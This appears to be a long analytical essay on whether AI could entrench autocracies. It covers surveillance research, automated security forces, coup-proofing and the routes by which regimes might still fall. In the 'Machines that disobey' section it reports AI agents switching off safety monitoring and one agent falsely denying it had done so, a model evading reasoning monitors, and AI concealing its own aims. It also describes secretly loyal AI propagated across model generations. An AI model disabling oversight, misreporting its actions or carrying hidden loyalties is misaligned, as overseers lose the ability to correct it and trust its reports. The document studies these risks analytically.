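Digital technology helps protesters as well as police, since people can organise on the same phones that the police monitor. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, modelled both effects. In their model, the government puts effort *r* into preventive repression, which stops the opposition from organising with probability *S*(*r*). The opposition puts effort *p* into mobilising and, if it hasn't been stopped, brings the government down with probability *G*(*p*). The government therefore falls with probability [1 − *S*(*r*)] × *G*(*p*).

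Better technology makes it easier for the government to prevent opposition and for the opposition to organise. The government responds with more prevention, partly because it is easier and partly because it expects a more active opposition. The opposition may organise more or less than before, because the government is also more likely to stop it.

In a simple version with invented numbers, the government's effort, *r*, and the opposition's effort, *p*, each equal that side's probability of success. Effort costs the government *ar*²/2 and the opposition *bp*²/2. If each side responds as well as it can to the other, *r* = 1/(1 + *ab*) and *p* = *a*/(1 + *ab*). Both *a* and *b* start at 2.

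| Change in technology | Prevention succeeds | Opposition wins if it organises | Government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| Both sides' costs halve | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Opposition's costs halve, government's fall by a quarter | 40% | 60% | 36% |
| Only the opposition's costs halve | 33% | 67% | 44% |

Dragu and Lupu prove that preventive repression increases whenever technology improves, even if the improvement helps only the opposition. The government's chance of falling can go up or down, so more surveillance doesn't prove that a regime is safer.

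The model also shows why studying only movements that organised can be misleading. When both sides' costs halve, an organised opposition wins 50% of the time instead of 40%, but the government is safer because half of the would-be movements never organise. Datasets of resistance campaigns leave out most movements that never organise, so they could miss much of what surveillance does. The model's main limitation is that it treats the government as a single actor, which leaves out coups.

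Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, examined how Chinese authorities used better information. A ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from mildly discontented people may have to use public services to keep everyone content. With better information, the ruler can identify and arrest the committed opponents and spend less on everyone else.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that China introduced in stages. Its first phase connected population records to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone blacklisted for petitioning the authorities bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. Counties in prefectures that had completed this phase by 2005 then increased public security spending by about 4% to 12% more than other counties did, while their spending on welfare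 and agriculture grew less.

The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties. Political arrests there rose by about 0.1 per county each year relative to other counties, close to a doubling given the average of 0.13 across all counties. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most active dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but could not tell which. The study did not measure protest or regime survival.

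Better targeting has not necessarily reduced violence. Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings increased when digital repression did. Egypt's government, for example, put spying software on dissidents' phones and used what it learned to arrest at least 33 opposition figures. The cross-country result deserves some caution because the ratings of digital repression and of violence come from the same wider research project, and experts may give a government worse ratings on everything in a bad year.

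Prevention is hard to study because a protest that never happens leaves little evidence. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) offers an indirect way to measure it. In the paper's model, a regime blocks a protest if it seems likely enough. Suppose a protest would harm the regime five times as much as blocking it would. The regime should then act whenever it sees more than a 20% chance of protest. If technology halved the harm from blocking, the threshold would fall to 10%. Under a regime that prevents many protests, those that still happen should therefore be ones few people expected.

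Andirin and colleagues applied this idea to security alerts that a risk-management company sent to business clients between 2010 and 2019. They classed a month as preventive if no alert warned of a protest in advance. They measured suppression separately, from reports of violence and arrests at protests. The method can misclassify contentment as fear, because a month when nobody wants to protest also produces no warnings. But it correctly identified prevention in several periods of martial law, including some months when protests occurred.

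Andirin and colleagues found that governments used more prevention, but not more suppression, when the prices of their commodity exports rose. This suggests that oil money protects autocrats partly by paying for police work that stops protests before they start. Foreign governments were more likely to impose sanctions after suppression but not after prevention, which gives rulers another reason to prefer prevention. The study tested the effect of revenue, not surveillance technology, so it doesn't measure what difference better technology makes.

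### The people behind Chinese surveillance

The political scientist Minxin Pei used local government yearbooks to work out how Chinese surveillance operates. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor, he argued that it relies mainly on labour and organisation, not facial recognition or big data. He estimates that ordinary informants make up 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or about 10 to 15 million people, most of them unpaid. That estimate excludes the more specialised informants whom the police recruit.

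These informants help explain why China needs so few secret police. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) puts the main domestic security agency at about 100,000 agents. East Germany's Stasi had 91,000 full-time officers for a far smaller population, and China would need 8.4 million to match that ratio. Instead, the Communist Party spreads the work among universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies.

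Pei estimates that two mass surveillance programmes keep between 7.3 and 12.7 million people on their lists. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Watching everyone on the lists this closely would take at least 36 million people, about 18 times the number of uniformed police. Pei thinks an economic slump could overwhelm the system if it drove another 1% of the population to protest or other anti-government activity. A slump would also leave local governments, which pay about 85% of domestic security costs, with less money to maintain the equipment.

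People can also avoid the technology. Pei notes that some protesters against China's Covid lockdowns in November 2022 wore masks and hoods, and that people can switch off their phones or wrap them in foil. Officials and informants then have to find out where someone is and what they are doing.

This is compatible with the finding that facial recognition reduces unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying the software, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Software may replace some patrols while people still recruit informants, visit targets and make arrests. But Pei warns that outsiders know much more about what equipment the police have bought than about how they use it. This warning applies to Beraja and colleagues' study, which counted contracts and could not observe how the police used the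 software.

If Pei is right, other autocracies will gain less from Chinese surveillance equipment than China has, because they cannot also import a party that reaches into workplaces and neighbourhoods. Pei attributes the Chinese Communist Party's survival since 1989 only partly to surveillance, because a booming economy also left fewer people with a reason to oppose it. He thinks only insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi Jinping's rule.

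Informants may also create resentment that cameras do not. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020), a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities, found that both kinds discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less damage to people's trust in one another and to their view of the regime as legitimate. Students' answers are only weak evidence of how people would behave in a crisis, but they suggest digital surveillance may provoke less of the backlash that secret police sometimes cause.

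### Regimes that fell despite digital controls

Some of the regimes with the strictest digital controls have fallen. Frantz and colleagues scored about 90 regimes on digital controls, and Ben Ali's Tunisia had the third-highest average, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan. Sudan, Bangladesh and Syria were also in the top quarter, and all three regimes have fallen since the data ended in 2017.

Bangladesh's internet shutdown did not stop the 2024 protests. Digital controls may have delayed earlier protests there, but they did not determine what the soldiers would do. In Syria, monitoring civilians could do little to stop rebels who already held territory. Sudan's generals removed Omar al-Bashir after months of demonstrations.

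These cases show that digital repression does not guarantee a regime's survival, but not that it has no effect. The governments that use it most may do so because they are in the most danger, and some might have fallen sooner without it. North Korea, Turkmenistan, Saudi Arabia and China all had high scores and are still under the same regimes.

Newer research has not yet filled the gap on survival:

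- Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared the design and use of six AI systems, including a Chinese policing platform and a Russian surveillance system.
- *The Decline of Arab Network Activism Amid Digital Authoritarianism or Self-Restraint* (2026) attributes a fall in online activism partly to algorithmic control and partly to users' fear of surveillance.
- Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, examined online disinformation as a defence against rival elites in 81 autocracies, but their data end in 2014.

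None of these studies measures whether newer AI has helped a regime survive, and it may be years before anyone can. Frantz and colleagues had about 60 autocracies in their data in a typical year. At the failure rate they observed, about seven would fall in three years. Even if newer AI had cut that risk by a fifth in every one of them, between five and six would still fall.

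## The case that AI could replace the people rulers depend on

Nobody has yet measured how the newest AI affects a regime's survival, so the case that it could matter far more than earlier digital controls rests on reasoning from why past autocracies fell. In most cases, people stopped doing something the ruler needed. Soldiers deserted the Shah, Soviet republics withheld taxes from Gorbachev's government, and Bangladesh's generals would not enforce Hasina's curfew. Cameras and spying software help the people who keep a ruler in power, but a sufficiently capable AI could do those people's work, so their refusal would no longer matter.

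In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this spreads power through society. They say this could change if AI can control robots and outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. One person with such systems could seize a state without recruiting supporters, then keep it by replacing any allies who had helped. Most of the report is about seizing power, but a ruler already in office could replace allies in the same way.

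AI would not have to replace everyone a ruler depends on. In Boix and Svolik's example, allies can no longer threaten to govern without the ruler once the ruler personally controls more than 40% of the country's power. A ruler with 30% could pass that threshold by adding machines that only the ruler controlled.

| People | What their refusal can lead to | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldiers and riot police** | A coup, or an uprising that nobody stops | Guard buildings, disperse crowds and make arrests |
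| **Informers and censors** | An uprising that takes the government by surprise | Find organisers before a crowd forms |
| **Administrators** | Lost revenue, or an honest count of a lost election | Collect taxes, pay wages and apply rules as ordered |
| **Advisers** | A coup, or a fatal misjudgement | Give competent advice without seeking power |
| **Workers who pay taxes** | Strikes, an empty treasury or forced reforms | Produce most of the state's income |

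Informers, censors, administrators and advisers work mostly with information, and AI agents can already read documents, write reports and code, and complete long computer tasks with little supervision. Machines are much further from replacing soldiers and police.

### Soldiers and riot police

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which security forces restrain a government. If a government harms its soldiers or the part of the population they come from, the soldiers may stage a coup or stand aside while others overthrow it. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders. An autonomous weapon would have no ties to protesters and no career to protect under the next government.

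The war in Ukraine provides the best evidence of what armed machines can do. CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth* reports that Ukraine aims to produce at least 50,000 ground robots in 2026 and used them on more than 7,000 missions in April. Many carry supplies, but some fight. One robot with a machine gun defended a position for 45 days with help from aerial drones. In February, robots and drones cleared a Russian strongpoint near Kupiansk without any Ukrainian soldiers entering the battlefield. Andriy Biletskyi, a Ukrainian corps commander, thinks ground robots could reduce the need for frontline infantry by up to 30% this year.

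People still control most of these machines, sometimes from 50 km away. A Ukrainian officer says in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* that, in some conditions, Russian drones and rough terrain stop the robots from reaching their destination four times out of five. Another officer, quoted in Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields*, says success always depends on how well commanders, staff and operators are trained. *Ground Robots Are Arriving on the Front Lines* (Hartman, Philips and Panter, 2026) reports that autonomy on the ground has long lagged behind autonomy in the air, but that the gap is starting to close. DARPA, the American military research agency, has tested four ground vehicles that detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war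 robots*.

A city with paved roads and no enemy drones would be easier for a robot to cross than eastern Ukraine, but riot police mostly push, block and arrest people, and robots do little of this. Nearly 50 traffic-police robots work in about eight Chinese cities, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). They spot violations and issue warnings without remote control, but they carry no guns, and human officers still handle enforcement (Popa, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, 2026). iProfesional's *Evalúan el uso de robots cuadrúpedos y humanoides en la policía* (2026) reports that two other Chinese robots in a police trial were not ready to patrol public streets because they still relied on basic routines and factory-programmed movements.

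Today's machines can therefore warn a crowd or shoot at it, but they cannot do most of what riot police do between warning and shooting. A ruler who relied on machines alone would often have to choose between tolerating a protest and committing a massacre.

Even before weapons are fully autonomous, remotely controlled ones could weaken the army's check on a ruler by reducing the number of soldiers the ruler needs. Suppose it takes 20,000 soldiers to hold a capital, and the ruler trusts only 5,000, who come from the same region or sect. If each operator can do the work of four soldiers, the trusted 5,000 are enough. Bahrain's monarchy already recruits selectively to get soldiers it can trust, and automation would let rulers with a smaller loyal group rely on trusted soldiers too. The equipment could be affordable. CEPA reports a price of $50,000 for a robot with a machine gun, so 10,000 would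 cost $500 million, less than half the annual American aid to Egypt's army in 2011. However, no force has yet shown that one operator can replace four soldiers when confronting a crowd.

### Informers and censors

Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) describes systems that do part of an informer's job by identifying protest organisers in advance from phone metadata, social media posts, contact networks and facial images. It reports that cameras cluster where opposition parties organise, and that police rarely need to break up a protest once its organisers know the authorities have seen them.

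AI could also end the shortage of watchers that Pei found in China. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a single AI company might run billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if the software becomes as efficient as the brain. Ten million copies would be enough to assign about one to each person on China's surveillance lists, and they would work day and night.

Deciding whom to watch is harder. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that every prediction system makes mistakes. A system that treats too many people as risky provokes a backlash, and one that treats too few that way misses real threats. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 5,000 of whom will organise protests. A system that flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else will list about 504,000 people, fewer than one in 100 of whom are organisers.

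Human police could not investigate half a million people, but AI agents could examine every file again. If a second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would cut the list to about 9,000 people, nearly half of them organisers. Two systems trained on the same data would probably share many mistakes, so the list would shrink less. Someone would still have to visit or arrest the people on it.

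### Administrators and advisers

Officials decide how strictly to apply the law, and some use that freedom to protect people or enrich themselves. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if the government can control them, would not take bribes, build their own power bases or defy orders out of conviction. Forethought is especially concerned about bodies meant to check a ruler, such as electoral commissions. It also notes that governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they lack staff. With cheap AI, a ruler could audit every opposition donor's taxes while leaving supporters alone.

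The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, aims to move half of government operations to AI agents within two years and has signed up 17 partners to help (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). The project covers strategy, foresight and policy as well as routine services (ANI, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). But the government is also training more than 80,000 employees to work with AI agents (Ata, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, 2026), so it still relies on people. If an agent prepares a permit or a tax bill but an official has to approve it, the official can still refuse.

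*The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) argues that autocrats choose advisers partly for loyalty, which further distorts the information they receive, and cites Ceaușescu's fall as an example. Choosing for competence is also dangerous, because capable lieutenants can build their own power bases. An AI adviser could in principle be competent without wanting the ruler's job. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) adds that AI could process information centrally on a scale that Soviet planners could not manage.

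An AI adviser would need evidence that officials had not falsified, such as payment records, satellite images and private messages. It could read the messages to uncover the opinions that, in Kuran's theory, people hide in public. The ruler would then know how unpopular the government was, while citizens would still not know one another's views. That advantage would let the ruler make concessions or arrests in the right places before a protest began.

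### Workers who pay taxes

Von Knebel reviews why rulers agreed to share power. Wars required mass armies, which were easier to raise when governments gave soldiers political rights, so most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* similarly argues that gunpowder favoured democracy by making large numbers of ordinary soldiers decisive. Industrial economies later needed educated workers, which gave elites a reason to support public schooling and other redistribution. If machines did the fighting and most of the skilled work, rulers would have less to gain from granting political rights or supporting redistribution.

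This part of the case applies mainly to regimes that end when insiders change the rules, because von Knebel focuses on reforms led from above and leaves out revolutions. The evidence is also limited, since modern democracy is recent and many things changed at the same time. But it suggests that AI could prevent an ending that involves no confrontation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, and that this helped turn both into democracies two generations later. An autocrat with AI workers could have a modern economy without educating the people who might later demand a vote.

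Income from automated production could also work like oil revenue. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 80 of it from taxes on people's work. A strike by half the workforce would cost it 40. If only 20 came from people's work and the rest from automated companies, the same strike would cost it 10. Oil has helped autocracies survive, although researchers disagree about how. Forethought expects AI income to make governments less answerable to their citizens in a similar way, as do Kulveit and colleagues.

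AI could make a ruler even less dependent on workers than oil wealth does. Oil companies still employ people, and strikes by Iranian oil workers in late 1978 cut off much of the Shah's income. A fully automated industry would have no workers to strike. Von Knebel suggests that rulers might still provide basic services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such autocracies could be the most stable of all because many citizens would support them.

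Replacing workers is the least advanced of these replacements. Labor still accounts for about 60% of American national income, a share that Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable for over a century. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. However, robots cannot yet do most manual jobs.

### Watching the inner circle

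A ruler could direct the tools used to monitor the public at generals and ministers, since monitoring the public does little to stop a coup. AI could scan their messages, track their finances and flag repeated meetings between commanders who have no official business with each other. Plotters are particularly vulnerable to this surveillance because they have to recruit others in secret.

Suppose a plot needs ten recruits, and approaching each one carries a 5% chance that the ruler finds out. The plotters then have about a 60% chance of staying hidden. If AI raises the risk to 20% per approach, that chance falls to 11%. If a coup succeeds half the time once it begins, the plotters' overall chance of success drops from 30% to about 5%. The allies in the earlier example needed a chance above 30% to rebel, so the ruler could deter them without paying them more.

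Rulers have always spied on their colleagues, but they have needed a security chief to do it, and that person is well placed to lead a plot. An AI system that reported only to the ruler could watch the security chief too. The ruler would also learn far more about these colleagues, who would learn nothing new about the ruler.

Much of this is desk work that current systems could do if they had the data, but officers can still leave their phones behind and talk outdoors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that researchers are testing AI for accurate lie detection, which could help governments find dissenters. A reliable lie detector would be more useful against a small inner circle than against the public, because a ruler could question every general each month.

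### After the ruler's death

AI could make a succession safer by carrying out the ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. The ruler could keep the heir's name secret, so that plotters had nobody to rally around, and order automated forces to obey the heir once the ruler died. Human insiders might ignore such an order, as insiders in Uzbekistan ignored the constitution in 2016.

In the earlier example, two equally strong contenders fought because fighting was worth 10 to each and agreeing was worth only 6. If automated forces defended the chosen heir and cut a rival's chance of winning to 10%, fighting would be worth 2. The rival would then accept the heir, even if they had no respect for the dead ruler's wishes.

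80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, describes a more extreme possibility, in which a dictator gives an AI control of the army, surveillance and cybersecurity and tells it to keep pursuing the same goals. Digital error correction could prevent those goals from drifting over time, so the regime would not need a human successor who shared the ruler's aims. No government has given an AI comparable authority, and 80,000 Hours thinks a dictator who tried this would have only about a 5% chance of success, even if the technology made it possible. But that estimate is for ruling much of the world for thousands of years, and keeping a single regime in place after its ruler dies would be far easier.

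### What would have to be true

All of this depends on AI reliably obeying the ruler. Forethought does not expect this by default, because governments and developers will face pressure to build systems that follow the law. It fears that leaders will override such safeguards, especially in a crisis, and an autocrat would meet less resistance than an elected leader. But whoever builds or supplies a system could secretly make it loyal to someone else, which would leave the ruler no safer than with a disloyal army. Existing examples of such hidden loyalties are basic and easy to detect, but Forethought expects more advanced ones to be much harder to find.

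*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty, since a ruler can neither punish an AI nor inspire it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that permanent loyalty will be easier to secure from AI than from people. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal system and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. That would prevent loyalty from fading, but it would also reproduce any fault in the original, so identical machines might all refuse orders at once, which human soldiers rarely do.

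The ruler also has to control the hardware. The UAE's platform runs inside government infrastructure, but its partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*). Ukraine's robots rely partly on Starlink, an American company's satellite network. A ruler whose machines need foreign chips, updates or communications needs fewer people at home but depends more on foreign companies and governments.

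Finally, the ruler has to automate enough before rivals react. As in Sudduth's model of purges, generals who expect machines to make a later coup harder have strong reason to attempt one now. Forethought suggests that a leader might avoid alarming them because military competition can make each purchase look like ordinary modernisation, a crisis can justify haste, and automated laboratories and factories could eventually build weapons in secret.

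Without such factories, large-scale automation would be hard to hide. One Ukrainian manufacturer told CEPA that replacing most of the country's frontline soldiers would take 150,000 to 200,000 ground robots a year, three to four times Ukraine's production target for 2026. A ruler who only needed to hold a capital in peacetime could manage with far fewer, and the generals would have less warning.

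## The case that AI would leave some routes open

A ruler who replaced generals, riot police and tax officials with machines would still have to worry about anyone who could change what the machines did. Foreign governments could still attack, and the ruler would still grow old. If AI closed some routes to collapse, some of the risk might shift to others, as seems to have happened when African rulers lowered their risk of a coup but raised their risk of civil war. How much of the risk shifted would depend on which weaknesses are limited to today's AI and which would remain however much AI improved.

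### Whoever can alter the machines

In Svolik's model, allies matter because they can remove the ruler. In an automated regime, the people who train the systems, hold the passwords or approve the updates would have that power. There might be fewer of them than there are generals, and they would need fewer accomplices. In the earlier example, each approach to a recruit carried a 20% risk of exposure, so a plot that needed ten recruits had an 11% chance of staying hidden. An engineer who needs only one accomplice has an 80% chance. If half of the plots that stay hidden succeed, the engineer's overall chance of success is 40%, above the 30% at which the ruler's allies found a coup worthwhile.

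Forethought describes how such a plot might work without human accomplices. The head of an AI project replaces the staff with obedient AI, then orders it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to the head. Each generation does the same to the next, until a system with the hidden loyalty reaches the army. Ken Thompson showed a simpler version of this in 1984, in which a compiler, the program that turns code into working software, passes a hidden back door to later compilers without leaving a trace in their source code.

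People who run a ruler's surveillance can also bring down a regime accidentally. Vladimiro Montesinos, Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief in Peru, secretly filmed himself bribing politicians and others, which gave him a hold over them. In September 2000 a television channel broadcast one of the tapes, and Fujimori was out of office by the end of November. Smaller abuses are more common. During a banking scandal in 2022, local officials in China's Henan province reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. The officials were protecting themselves, but this damaged public trust in a system that the national government relied on.

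A ruler could respond by dividing control, much as rulers have created rival armed forces. Forethought advises democracies to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that nobody can direct enough of it to stage a coup, and an autocrat could do the same. If every change to the system needed approval from five people in separate organisations, the engineer would need four accomplices, which would cut the chance of staying hidden to 41% and the overall chance of success to about 20%. But any of the five could block a change the ruler urgently wanted, so the ruler would again depend on other people's cooperation.

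AI could take over the approvals too, if the ruler trusted whoever built it. A ruler who obtained a system that was certain to be loyal could use it to check all the others, which would mostly close this route. Advances in AI don't guarantee such a system, because more capable AI might also be better at hiding whom it served. The route therefore stays open in principle for any ruler who has to rely on someone else's assurances about what the AI will do.

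### Machines that disobey

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. On 3 October an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had taken an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search of the chat history as a reason to suppress the alerts. Three days later OpenAI discovered that another agent, assigned to migrate a program, had removed the program's connection to the monitoring system to match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user it had not done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

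Both cases involved coding agents at a software company. They are evidence that present systems can disable a safeguard during routine work and then give a false account of it, but not that a regime's AI systems would turn against the regime or abandon it. Still, an agent that made the same mistake while monitoring a ruler's generals could leave the ruler unprotected without anyone noticing.

Human guards are unreliable too, but they rarely all fail at once. If each of 1,000 guards has an independent 1% chance of failing on the day of an uprising, about ten will fail and the rest will hold the palace. If 1,000 identical machines share a fault that has a 1% chance of appearing that day, usually none will fail, but one time in 100 they all will. A ruler could reduce this danger by using several different systems, but would then have to trust more suppliers.

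OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found that Astra could evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, though mostly in tests that instructed it to do so. According to The Stack, Astra's reasoning often leaves out the evidence of misbehaviour that a monitor needs. A ruler might therefore get AI systems that disobey less often but are harder to check.

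Simple mistakes like the ones at OpenAI probably leave a route open only until AI improves. A worse danger may remain even then, because a capable AI could conceal aims of its own. Forethought suggests that someone might seize power with the help of such a system and later lose it to the system. If that happened to an autocracy, the regime would fall to an AI rather than to a human rival, an ending with no precedent in the historical data.

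### Attacks from abroad

Foreign occupation has directly ended very few autocracies since 1946, but foreign powers do not need the population's cooperation to attack, so replacing people with machines does little to stop them. It also gives them more targets, because automated police would need data centres, electricity, chips and communication links. Damage to any of these could stop thousands of machines at once. Disconnecting the machines from the internet might not protect them. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant around 2009, even though the plant's control systems were not online. The plant's operators saw normal readings while the centrifuges were failing.

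Suppliers could do similar damage by refusing to sell. A few firms, most prominently Nvidia, dominate production of advanced chips. Jennifer Pan, a Stanford political scientist interviewed by Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, points out that governments using Chinese or American models for surveillance would lose them if Beijing or the American companies cut off access. Such a supplier would have much the same power as a patron. Najibullah's government in Afghanistan fell about four months after Soviet deliveries stopped, but a company could cut off a model running on its own computers within minutes.

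A ruler can prepare for an outage by stockpiling chips, spreading data centres around the country and running open-weight models, which anyone can download and no supplier can switch off remotely. An outage would also do the ruler little harm unless somebody was ready to use it. After years of effective surveillance, the opposition might have no organisation that could exploit a few hours of freedom.

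The route still stays open in principle for most autocracies, because their attackers will have better AI too. The exception might be the country that leads in AI. Forethought thinks very rapid progress could give one country extreme dominance over the rest, and its ruler might then face no threat from outside.

### Death, incapacity and the heirs

*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) recounts that microphones at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025 picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both in their seventies, discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. A ruler might arrange for automated forces to obey a secret heir, but those forces would need a way to detect that the ruler had died or could no longer govern.

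Anyone who could certify that the ruler was unfit to rule could start the succession early. In Tunisia in 1987, Ben Ali took the presidency by having seven doctors declare his predecessor, Habib Bourguiba, unfit to rule. The ruler could avoid this risk by letting nobody else transfer control, but then a stroke might leave no one able to command the machines. When Stalin had his fatal stroke in 1953, he lay on the floor for hours because his guards were afraid to enter his room.

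Automation might also make a fight between heirs more likely. In Geddes's account, officers dread one part of the army fighting another, which gives rival factions a reason to settle. Two heirs who each controlled half of the automated forces would have less reason to settle, because neither would have to persuade soldiers to fire on their former comrades.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes one way a regime might survive its ruler's death. The ruler could give an AI the goal of enforcing a constitution and check later versions of the AI against a stored original. The piece also suggests that advanced AI could lead to treatments that greatly extend human life, or to digital minds that never age. If any of this worked, a ruler's death would threaten the regime only until the technology arrived.

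But an AI strong enough to enforce the succession could also enforce the ruler's promises to allies. Dictators have refused to give courts that power, so a ruler might delay giving it to an AI until it was too late, as many have delayed naming a human heir. The route is open for now, and technical progress alone would not close it.

### What frightened people hide from the ruler

Regimes also fall because their leaders make terrible decisions. Argentina's junta invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, believing that Britain would not fight for them. It lost the war in June, and an elected president took office the following year. Surveillance of Argentine dissidents could not have corrected the junta's mistake about Britain.

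The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that AI could turn the concentration of information, once a handicap for dictatorships, into their decisive advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) disagreed in *Spirals of Delusion*. Officials whose careers depend on good figures falsify them, and citizens who fear punishment hide what they think. An AI trained on such data learns a false picture of the country. Government actions based on that picture may produce more misleading data, and there is no free press or opposition to point out the mistake.

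More data would not necessarily help a ruler measure opposition. Suppose 60% of people oppose the government and one in four of them admits it, so the ruler's system measures opposition at 15%. The government then becomes harsher. Opposition rises to 80%, but only one opponent in ten admits it, so the system measures 8%. Measured opposition has fallen by almost half, although actual opposition has grown by a third. Surveying every adult in the country would produce the same error.

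Software learns to recognise dissent from examples, and people who censor themselves leave few of them. The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from the political scientist Eddie Yang. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) reports that Yang used ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a Chinese company's model for scoring how politically sensitive a post is. Training on more censored posts barely improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly.

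That result weakens the claim that repression must deprive a ruler's AI of the information it needs, since a government can censor its own citizens and still learn from people writing freely abroad. Law thinks foreign data helps only partly, because people in China use coded language that exiles do not, and says human censors still decide ambiguous cases. Yang, in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, also doubts that better algorithms, more computing power or more data would be enough. The test measured only how well software recognises sensitive posts, not how well a ruler understands the country or whether a regime falls.

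*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* goes further and argues that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible, because real threats are so rare that false alarms will always far outnumber them. This is too strong. In the earlier example of protest organisers, adding a second check whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's raised the share of real organisers on the list from under 1% to nearly half. Some errors would remain, but they could be few enough for the police to handle. Margaret Roberts, interviewed alongside Pan, notes that greater accuracy might also strengthen surveillance by causing less backlash.

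Better AI could therefore solve much of the problem of frightened citizens hiding their views, especially if it relied on what people do and say in private. It would help less when a ruler does not want to hear bad news. In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises the stakes of losing power. The dictator then values loyalty over competence in subordinates, which makes serious mistakes more likely.

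A competent AI adviser could break that cycle, but a ruler might insist on one whose answers agreed with official doctrine. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* describes a study in which adding a small amount of Chinese state-scripted media to a model's training data systematically changed its answers to political questions. A ruler whose adviser was trained on the regime's propaganda might mistake that propaganda for independent advice. This weakness would last as long as rulers could choose what their advisers treated as true.

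### Unemployment and sudden shifts of wealth

*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that investment in AI is a bet on the declining value of human labour, and that authoritarian states are as exposed to the consequences as democracies. People who lose their work may riot. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that English parishes with threshing machines, which replaced farm labourers, were more likely to have riots in the early 1830s. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near the riots then elected more supporters of the reform that extended the vote in 1832.

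Some autocracies have survived mass unemployment. China's state companies laid off around 30 million workers between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s. Tens of thousands protested in the cities of Daqing and Liaoyang in 2002, but the government responded with payments and arrests and stayed in power. However, other industries were growing quickly then, which might not be the case if AI replaced workers everywhere.

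A government that owned the machines could pay people to stay quiet, as oil states have done. Unemployed people may be angrier than workers but have less power over the ruler because they cannot strike. Where the ruler controls the income and shares it, automation probably causes instability only during the transition.

The danger is greater for regimes that do not own the machines. Cambodia earns much of its export income by sewing clothes and shoes for foreign buyers. If robots elsewhere did this work more cheaply, its government would have more unemployed people and less money to pay them or the police, and better AI would make this worse. Nobody has yet shown that automation has destabilised a modern autocracy, so this part of the case rests on reasoning and older examples.

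### AI in opponents' hands

Opponents of a regime can use AI too. Roberts suggests that it could do some of the work of the independent organisations that China's government has suppressed. A few people with AI agents could search millions of official documents for evidence of corruption without holding a meeting that the police could break up. Agents could also translate appeals, plan routes and invent coded phrases faster than censors could learn them. Pan adds that China's leading models have mostly been open-weight, so people can modify them to remove political restrictions.

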